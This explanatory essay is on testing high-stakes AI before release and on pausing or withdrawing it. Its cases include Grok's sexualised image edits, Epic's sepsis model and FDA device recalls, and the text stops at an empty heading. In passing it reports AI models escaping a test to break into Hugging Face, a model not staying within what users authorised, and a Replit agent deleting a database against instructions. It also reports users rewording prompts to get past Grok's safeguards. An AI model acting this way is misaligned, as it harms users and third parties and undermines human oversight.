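# Testing high-stakes AI before release, and pausing or withdrawing it when failure or misuse becomes likely

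## What releasing first and apologising later means

Most AI products run on their maker's own computers and reach the public through a website or an app, so a company can give millions of people a new feature in a day and remove it just as fast. That makes it tempting to launch before anyone has shown how the system behaves in unusual conditions or when people try to abuse it, and to deal with problems later. Usually, the company launches, outsiders find a harm, and the company apologises and then repairs some of what it launched. By August 2026 this was common enough for *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) to treat it as an industry habit, with a Google Earth feature that lasted a single day as one example.

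### Two small cases

Meta, which owns Instagram, launched the image generator Muse Image on a Tuesday in July 2026. One option let people name any public Instagram account in a request, and Muse Image would use that account's pictures in the result. Meta had turned the option on for everybody. Account holders who objected had to find "sharing and reuse" in their settings and turn it off, The National explained. Talent agencies warned their clients about identity theft, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined in. That Friday, Meta removed the option, conceding that it had "missed the mark", but kept the image generator. Meta's statement, printed by Social Media Today, covers only the naming of public accounts, though some coverage, including The National's, reads as if Meta had scrapped the whole tool.

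According to TRT World, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people in 2024, about three weeks after launch, because it had drawn Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google promised "extensive testing" before restoring the function.

In both cases the company could end the problem by removing one function, and it did so quickly.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned the social network X at the time and has since been taken over by SpaceX. Users can write a request to Grok's X account under someone's photo, and the chatbot posts its answer publicly, including any pictures. Just before Christmas 2025, X added a button for editing any image on the platform, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. On 31 December, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini generated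 by Grok. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photos, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

Three groups tried to measure what followed. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported one count for the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, gave them a total of more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They cautiously estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

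The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. For *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, and an AI tool marked 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. A higher figure is to be expected, because the group covered a slightly longer period, counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, even in an ordinary beach picture. The sample also held 101 sexualised images of people who looked clearly under 18, which suggests a total of about 23,000. Because that estimate rests on only 101 images, the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone.

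An earlier count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), covers more than 20,000 images. It reports that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. It also reports that 2% showed someone aged 18 or younger, four times the Center's share for children. But the two figures measure different things, because the 2% includes 18-year-olds and images that aren't sexualised. The 2% figure also relies on classifications by Google's Gemini model.

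None of these counts shows how many people had consented. The Center's researchers did not look at the requests or the original photos, so their findings do not support the phrase "three million non-consensual images". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) also overstates their findings by attributing to them a claim of 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. They wrote of sexualised images that appear to show children, and they took steps to avoid viewing illegal material. Musk is an old opponent of the Center and sued it in 2023, so the newspaper's separate count is useful. Even that lower count far exceeds the 43,000 videos held at its peak by one of the largest forums for faked sexual material, which closed in 2025.

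X's first restriction, which limited image-making to paying users, came on 8 January according to the newspaper, or 9 January according to the Center. Thubron (2026) reports in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* that free users could no longer get pictures by publicly replying to Grok, but could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the app, and that the separate Grok app had not changed.

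On 14 January, X announced a second round of restrictions. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users, and X promised to block such images by location in countries where they are illegal. Image creation through the account stayed behind the paywall, which xAI defended as a way to identify abusers (Agarwal, 2026, *Musk's xAI limits Grok's ability to create images on X after backlash*). In Britain, where such images are illegal, journalists at The Verge could still undress pictures of real women from free accounts, often just by rewording the request. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still supplied leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's own app and website still made sexual content in private.

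The new limits also did not remove images that had already been posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still online, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Musk had written the day before that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. This is a narrow defence, though it can be true alongside the Center's finding, because the Center counted sexualised images rather than naked ones.

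The problem is still only partly fixed. In June, *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new research in which users could still make such images. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still producing banned content (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to host CSAM content*).

### What governments did

Officials reacted within days. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman telling reporters about Grok's "spicy mode" for explicit content: "This is not spicy. This is illegal." The Commission also ordered X to keep all its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. After India's IT ministry demanded removals, X said it had taken down nearly 3,500 items and barred about 600 users, according to Business Standard's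 *X disables Grok's objectionable image generation for all users worldwide* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. California's attorney general opened an investigation.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties under examination, including a platform's duty to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. Ofcom called the limits of 14 January a "welcome development" but kept the case open. By the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had made no finding on whether X broke the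 law.

The European investigation was also undecided at the start of December. Its outcome depends partly on X's risk reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, and X has filed three annual reports under it. Vergnolle read them and found that none assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites press reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

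### Accident, misuse and the people harmed

Gemini's soldiers were an accidental failure. People asked for something ordinary and the system got it wrong. What protects against this is robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working when conditions differ from those it was built and tested in. With Grok, a great many users got exactly what they asked for, and that is misuse. The protection there is exploit resistance: how hard it is for someone to make a system do harm on purpose. A system can be good at one and poor at the other, so a company has to test for both. (Meta's option was neither an accident nor misuse. It worked as Meta intended, and people disliked the intention.)

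Calling a harm "misuse" does not settle who is at fault. xAI has relied heavily on the term. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. A safeguard is anything that limits harmful use of a model, such as trained refusals, filters, access rules or monitoring. The company replied that the culprits had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

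The courts must decide whether the weakness was deliberate, but the company's reply fits the first week of January badly. Many users simply asked Grok to remove the clothes, and it posted the result in public. They did not need a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The reply fits the period after 14 January better, when people had to reword their requests, though only slightly. The risk was also fairly well known. Branch, writing as an advocate for the consumer group Public Citizen, points out in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* that more than thirty organisations had written to the White House about Grok's safety months earlier.

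Grok also differs from Gemini in that it hurt people who had not chosen to use it. Someone who gets a silly picture from Gemini can stop using it, but the women and children in Grok's pictures could not protect themselves by changing a setting or switching to another product. One of the plaintiffs in a Tennessee lawsuit is a teenager whose abusers worked from high school yearbook and homecoming photos. A company that watches only its own users may not notice this kind of harm. On 6 January, when the number of these pictures was at its peak, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history.

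### The terms

A *high-stakes system* is one whose failure or misuse can cause death, serious injury, large financial loss, loss of rights, or harm to many people at once. Grok's image editing easily meets the last criterion. Whether a system is high-stakes depends on how it is used, since the same image generator can draw a toaster or edit a classmate's photo to remove their clothes. Some harms also can't be undone after an apology. Google could give its users a better picture, but X could delete only the post itself, not the copies that people had already saved.

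The *provider* makes a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. A provider can change the system for everyone, but a deployer can usually only stop using it. xAI is Grok's provider. American federal agencies are deployers, and they kept using Grok through January, while the Defense Secretary announced plans to bring it onto the Pentagon's networks. Branch argues that they should have suspended it pending a review, as ordinary risk management that presumes no wrongdoing. X and xAI belonged to the same group, which blurred the distinction between provider and deployer and partly explains why it was possible to dispute whether X's risk reports should cover Grok at all.

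There are also several ways of stopping, which news reports tend to run together.

| Term | What happens | In these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Someone stops a system, or one of its functions, for a time and means to bring it back | Google and Gemini's pictures of people |
| Rollback | The provider replaces the current version with an earlier one | X could have gone back to the version without the edit button |
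| Withdrawal | The provider ends the supply to users, whether or not it later returns | Meta and the option to name Instagram accounts |
| Recall | The provider gets back, repairs or disables copies that users already have | None, since these systems ran on the companies' own computers |

The measures X announced in January added safeguards to a system that kept running, which is why people could still get round each one by using the desktop site, the app or different wording. Pausing all image editing of real people, on X and on Grok's own app and website, would have closed those routes together while xAI worked on a better solution. It would also have removed a very popular feature, including for people who were doing nothing wrong.

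This raises the question of what a company must show before it releases a high-stakes system, and to whom. For Grok, such a requirement would have meant testing, before the edit button went live, what happened when a user told it to undress the person in a photo. The test would have taken minutes. A second question is what obliges someone to stop a system already in use. At least eight days passed between Musk's bikini picture and the first restriction. A *trigger* is an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to pause a system or decide whether to. One could have shortened that delay, provided it also named the person who had to act while engagement was rising.

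## Whether testing should come before release

A test of Grok's edit button would have taken a few minutes, and hardly anyone objects to tests that short. People disagree about tests that take weeks or months, cost money and find only some of the flaws. Some think a company should run these tests before releasing a high-stakes system to the public, while others think it learns more by releasing the system carefully and fixing problems as they appear.

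### The argument for testing first

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. A high-stakes system can do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Much of that harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk.
3. The company gains from releasing early, while other people bear much of the cost if something goes wrong.
4. Outsiders cannot inspect the system before launch, so they can't check the company's assurances or protect themselves.
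5. Therefore the company should test the system, and show that it passed, before releasing it.

The case for testing before release also depends on tests finding a fair share of the serious flaws and costing less than the harm they prevent. Most of the disagreement is about whether they do.

Some economic theory supports the first and third premises. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove harmful, in which case some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. People learn by waiting, because a disaster looks less likely the longer nothing goes wrong. In this model it is best to adopt slowly and speed up only once a disaster seems improbable. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally be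 adopted more slowly, because its capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness. Unregulated companies can adopt too fast, since they bear only part of the damage. The paper's example is AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for a democracy and still profitable for a social media platform.

Consent is harder to model. The women and children in Grok's pictures had not consented. But delay also harms people who didn't choose it, such as a patient whose illness a better diagnostic tool would have caught this year. This weakens the second premise, but the premise keeps some force because most people think it is worse to injure a stranger than to delay a benefit to one.

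The fourth premise was stronger a year ago. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) complained in *Catastrophic Liability* that the companies, or evaluators they had hired to test the finished product, did most of the checking, and that secrecy made their claims difficult or impossible to assess. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and in some cases to unreleased models. OpenAI signed under political pressure, after its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The arrangement still depends on OpenAI's consent, and it does not cover systems from companies that have signed no such deal.

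### The case for learning from use

OpenAI is the best-known defender of the other view, which it calls *iterative deployment*. The company releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from each to make the next safer. It had earlier taken the opposite approach, holding back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for fear of malicious use.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that releasing weaker systems first would mean fewer situations where everyone has only one chance to get things right, and would let people and governments adapt while the stakes were still fairly low. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it added that even extensive testing cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. The company had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it, so it did not mean that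 learning from use should replace testing.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest defence of releasing AI systems in order to learn from them. The argument depends on how AI progresses. If progress comes in small steps, each system is good practice for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If it comes in a sudden jump, the lessons from today's systems may not carry over, and it makes sense to treat even weak systems with great caution. OpenAI expects small steps, but concedes that a future model's risks might become unacceptable even given its benefits. It says it might then limit the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had produced.

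The latest version is more cautious in tone. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced and iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has figured out. But he promises to err on the side of caution when uncertain and to relax limits as evidence comes in, and he expects periods when OpenAI will have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

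It is well established that some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited use inside the company exposed failures that its tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. But OpenAI's own staff found those failures, under monitoring, before the public had the model. The case is therefore good evidence for trying a system on a small group, but rather weak evidence for releasing it to millions. A trial with a small group would still miss the rarest failures and the most unusual misuse, which only a large number of users will reveal.

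A company can also learn some of what real use would reveal about a new model before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing that model's answers and having the new model answer instead. The method forecasts common failures fairly well but misses rare ones. It requires conversations from an earlier release, which supports the case for iterative deployment. A company launching its first product has no such conversations of its own.

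Society needs time to adapt to AI, but time does little without deliberate effort. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point to pedestrian deaths in Britain, which fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. A great many pedestrians died before these measures worked. Releasing a system early helps society adapt only if somebody uses the extra time and the next system doesn't arrive before society has adapted.

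Delaying a release withholds its benefits. Bernardi and colleagues note that a restriction that keeps knowledge of virology from a terrorist may also keep it from students and scientists. A delay for testing is milder than a permanent restriction because the benefits still arrive, only later. The loss is trivial if a new image editor arrives a few weeks late, but serious if a tool that finds cancers arrives a few months late.

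Another objection concerns the burden of proof. In 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's account of its own history for subtly biasing OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A high-stakes system should instead have to be shown safe before release, because such evidence of danger usually comes only after people have been hurt. OpenAI has held a model to this requirement at least once, though it set the standard and judged the result itself. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

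### The Collingridge dilemma

Both sides can claim support from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who described the "dilemma of control" in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, whole economies depended on cars.

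An AI system becomes harder to change after release only in some respects. A provider that runs a system on its own computers can change it overnight, which no car maker in 1950 could do with cars it had already sold. But changing or withdrawing the system still becomes harder as businesses reorganise their work around it, other companies build products on it, and the provider comes to depend on the revenue. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after clear evidence that the models harm learning.

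*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma hopeless. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and where finding and fixing it cost little. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his remedies, which also include keeping several technical options open and preventing any one of them from becoming too entrenched. For an AI company, this means releasing in a way that lets it notice harm early and stop, which is close to the opposite of giving every user a new function on the first day.

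Croy raises a good objection. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and a company can't know how much to spend without some idea of which mistakes to expect. In 1908, nobody could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. He answers that ignorance comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than they could forecast the effects of the car in 1908. The same is true of AI. xAI did not need foresight to guess what some users would ask of a tool that edits photos of strangers, so the dilemma is little excuse in its case. It is a better excuse for the maker of an agent that works alone for days, because there is much less experience of how such systems fail.

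### Whether waiting teaches anything

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's dangers over time, regardless of how many people use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm is discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. The recommendation then often reverses, and it becomes better to adopt the technology quickly and stop if it proves harmful.

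His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period, but AI has a probability *µ* of being harmful, in which case it does damage *d*. The second period is given weight *δ*. Adopting AI fully at once has an expected value of *b − µd* in the first period. If AI proves harmful, the planner drops it and gets nothing in the second period. Otherwise the planner keeps it, so the second period adds an expected *δ(1 − µ)b*.

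Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a benefit of 1, that the damage it might do is 4, and that a second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI if the chance of harm were below 25%. If the planner can learn and can reverse the adoption, the limit rises to about 39%, because the planner learns something useful from an early loss. (The formula for this limit in Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign where his payoff equation requires a plus; the minus would give 61%.) If nobody can reverse the adoption, the planner should adopt fully at once only when the chance is below about 15%. So if the chance of harm is 20%, the planner should adopt fully when adoption is reversible and start more slowly when it isn't.

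Real systems fall between the two models. Laboratory tests can reveal that an image editor undresses people, but they can't reveal everything that millions of users will try. Gans remarks that learning can require a small amount of early adoption, which is roughly the idea behind staged release. His model also has a single planner who counts everybody's gains and losses together. That leaves out the second and third premises of the argument for testing first, since such a planner never benefits from harming a stranger.

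### Rivals

Companies often add that waiting is pointless because a competitor will release something similar anyway, so the harm will still occur and the careful company will only lose customers. This argument has some merit, because training an AI system to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company's claim in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. They conclude that restrictions on what developers build and release become harder to sustain as the number of developers grows.

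Even so, the argument assumes that the rival's product would do the same harm. Grok's image generator did so much harm partly because it was built into X, and a competitor's separate generator would not have replaced it. Releasing a system also puts pressure on competitors to release theirs, so a company that complains of a race may be speeding it up. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the things that might make it change its plans for continuous deployment.

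Every company can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will test properly. The argument is therefore a fairly good reason for a rule that binds them all, though a poor defence of any one company. Appeals for voluntary restraint have a weak record. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* reports no discernible pause. By September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, was saying that the industry needed to slow down and accept outside evaluation, and Altman endorsed the idea.

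A national rule does not bind foreign companies, and opponents of a slowdown told CBS News and others that restrictions on research could let China overtake the United States. This worry is serious for the most capable general models, where a lead of some months might matter to national security. It applies much less to a few weeks of testing for a hospital's triage software or an image editor.

### Drugs, aircraft and ordinary software

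Other industries have chosen between these approaches. A drug maker runs trials on growing numbers of people, and a regulator reviews the results before anyone may sell the drug. An aircraft maker needs a certificate for its design before the aircraft can carry passengers. Most software companies release a program when they think it is good enough, then send out fixes.

It makes sense to test drugs more strictly before release than most software, because a pill can't be corrected after a patient swallows it, whereas a crash in a word processor usually loses an afternoon's work. Aircraft software is held to the same rules as the rest of the aircraft. Kierans and colleagues describe its standard, DO-178C, which requires developers to document the software throughout its life so that regulators can audit it. They argue that such requirements helped innovation by making liability more predictable.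 This is plausible but not proven, since they have no comparison with an aviation industry that lacked those requirements.

AI resembles drugs and aircraft when it can permanently injure people, the people at risk can't judge the product for themselves, and it has a specific job. A system that reads mammograms, for example, has one task, and a regulator can test it on cases with known diagnoses. Approval before release also suits any system that people can download, because the maker can't correct copies it no longer controls.

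A general-purpose chatbot is harder to test before release. Its maker may replace it every few months, so approving one version gives only a little assurance about the next. It has no fixed purpose to test against, and CFG's *AI governance challenges part 2* explains that the danger of a general ability such as writing text depends on what someone uses it for. Tests also have to allow for thousands of users deliberately trying to make the chatbot cause harm, which drug trials don't have to do. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company finds it hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.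 That is probably true, but it amounts to admitting that nobody can yet show the system to be safe, which is a reason for a company to be more careful about what it releases.

So whether to require testing before release should depend on the use as well as the model. A hospital can insist on approval-style evidence before it lets a chatbot advise on emergency patients, even though millions of people use the same model to help with their letters under the looser software approach.

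Testing has its own risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new plane falling on people who weren't passengers during a test flight. Aircraft makers keep test flights away from crowds, and companies that test dangerous models need a similar precaution.

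### A worked example

In this example, with invented figures, a company has a system ready to launch. Testing it properly would delay the launch, which would cost $4 million. There is a 5% chance that the system has a severe flaw, and testing would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If the company releases the system with the flaw, it causes $200 million of harm, some of which the company can undo afterwards. If testing finds the flaw, the company fixes it and no harm occurs.

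The chance that a flaw exists and testing finds it is 5% × 60%, or 3%. On average, testing therefore prevents 3% of the harm that a flaw would cause and the company could not undo.

| Share of the harm the company can undo | Harm that remains | Average saving from testing | Saving minus the $4m delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | $6.0m | +$2.0m |
| 20% | $160m | $4.8m | +$0.8m |
| One third | $133m | $4.0m | 0 |
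| 80% | $40m | $1.2m | −$2.8m |

Testing saves $4.8 million if the company can undo only 20% of the harm, which is worth the delay, but only $1.2 million if it can undo 80%, which is not. With the flaw, the test and the delay unchanged, testing is worthwhile only if the company can undo less than a third of the harm. An equally effective test that cost $10,000 would be worth doing unless the company could undo practically all of the harm.

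The calculation leaves out who bears the loss. Suppose the company would pay for the whole delay but only a tenth of the lasting harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. In the 20% case, testing would then save the company $480,000 and cost it $4 million, so it would release the system untested, although testing would be better for everyone taken together. Testing would be in the company's own interest only if it had to pay for at least 83% of the lasting harm. The calculation also treats a $160 million loss spread over a million people as equal to the same loss falling on a few hundred, and it requires putting a price on a death or a child's humiliation.

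Someone, usually the company that wants to launch, also has to estimate the 5% chance of a flaw before doing the testing that would improve the estimate. In the 20% case, a small error is enough to reverse the decision. If the chance of a flaw is 4%, testing saves $3.84 million, which is less than the delay costs.

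## Testing for failure in ordinary use

The worked example above used an assumed 60% chance that testing finds a severe flaw. A real test's chance depends on which cases the testers choose, how many they run and what they count as a failure. This section covers tests of robustness in ordinary use. Testers have to prepare for attackers separately, because attackers look for the rare cases that an ordinary sample would miss.

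### What the system is for, and what counts as a failure

The first step is to write down where the system will work, who will use it and whom it will affect. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the test cases resemble real use. The maker of a driverless taxi built for Phoenix can leave snow out of the tests, provided it doesn't also run the taxi in Denver in winter.

Testers should define a serious failure before they see any results. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares language models under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, a wider one adds answers in which the model failed to refuse, and the widest adds gibberish. The measured gap between models depended on the definition. The choice has large effects in practice because the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number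 of uses.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as editing files or buying things. In one example, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a working database despite instructions not to. A plain success rate treats that the same as a badly formatted date. The paper instead grades the severity of each violation as low, medium or high. It keeps this safety score out of the overall average, because otherwise an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm the other 1% would look excellent.

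### The Epic Sepsis Model

A third step is to test the system on data from places that did not help build it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems before outsiders had tested it adequately. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic, whose records software more than half of American hospitals use, built and validated the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

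Researchers at the University of Michigan's health system published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They compared the model's scores with whether patients developed sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The usual measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the researchers found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

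Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a doctor acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. So the model had learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. The hospital had defined sepsis differently, in a way that was more useful for patients, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

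Timing can inflate a model's score in other ways. In a later analysis of 77,000 patients, the model reached 87% when the researchers counted predictions from every stage of the hospital stay. But the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) warns that the model may have been "cribbing" doctors' suspicions, and an alarm is of little use to a doctor who already suspects sepsis.

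Michigan was not an unusually bad case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three outside studies with more than 900,000 patients and reports 65%, with very large differences between hospitals. Hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses particularly need a good alarm, but the model did worse there, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

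Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, addresses criticisms of the first version's training data, and can be tuned on each hospital's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports how it performed across 227,091 encounters at four American health systems after it went live. It scored between 82% and 92%, in line with Epic's own figures, and beat the first version at all four. This is fairly strong evidence that Epic fixed much of the problem, but all four systems had tuned the model first, so the result doesn't cover hospitals that use it untuned. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

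The four systems also needed very different alarm settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to run its own test.

A model can also do well in its first outside test. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke University's hospitals in the emergency departments of another health system. A draft of the study reports scores of 91–96% at the four sites.

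### What happened to devices without clinical tests

Two studies compare AI medical devices that were tested clinically with devices that weren't. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets nearly all AI medical devices onto the market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but doesn't require a trial on patients.

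*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause, with 109 recalls. Of all the recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. However, nearly 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

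Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and year of clearance. This does not prove that testing would have prevented the recalls, since careful companies may both test more and build better devices. The study also relies on what companies reported publicly, and it leaves out faults that a company corrected through a software update without calling it a recall.

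A follow-up makes the link look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices up to August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without. But recall rates also varied with other features, such as whether a product combined software with hardware (12.1%) or was software alone (2.1%). After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such features, devices whose records did not show whether a clinical study existed had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with one (plausible range 0.84 to 3.52). That range includes 1, so there may be no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the rate was higher, a lenient standard.

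Together, the two studies moderately support the view that clinical testing before release prevents some recalls, but they do not establish how large the effect is.

### Changing the conditions

Even a good outside test mostly covers normal days. Testers should also disturb the conditions deliberately and see how much performance drops. Rabanser and colleagues do this for agents in three ways. They make the agent's tools time out or return errors, they change harmless details of its surroundings such as the date format or the order of columns in a database, and they reword instructions without changing the meaning ("cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan"). For each kind of disturbance they calculate

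robustness = accuracy under disturbance ÷ normal accuracy,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that normally completes 80 tasks out of 100, but only 60 when its tools misbehave, scores 0.75. The ratio needs the normal accuracy beside it, because an agent that completes 10 tasks out of 100 in both conditions scores a perfect 1.

Testers also repeat each task under identical conditions, because a language model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose clearly while overall reliability improved only a little. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is more reliable, though newer models may well do better.

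In a hospital, the disturbance might be a different scanner or a missing blood test. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital. The published results of 82–92% therefore describe the model under conditions where its maker expects it to work. A hospital with a slow laboratory needs another plan for patients like those left out.

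### Testing the people as well

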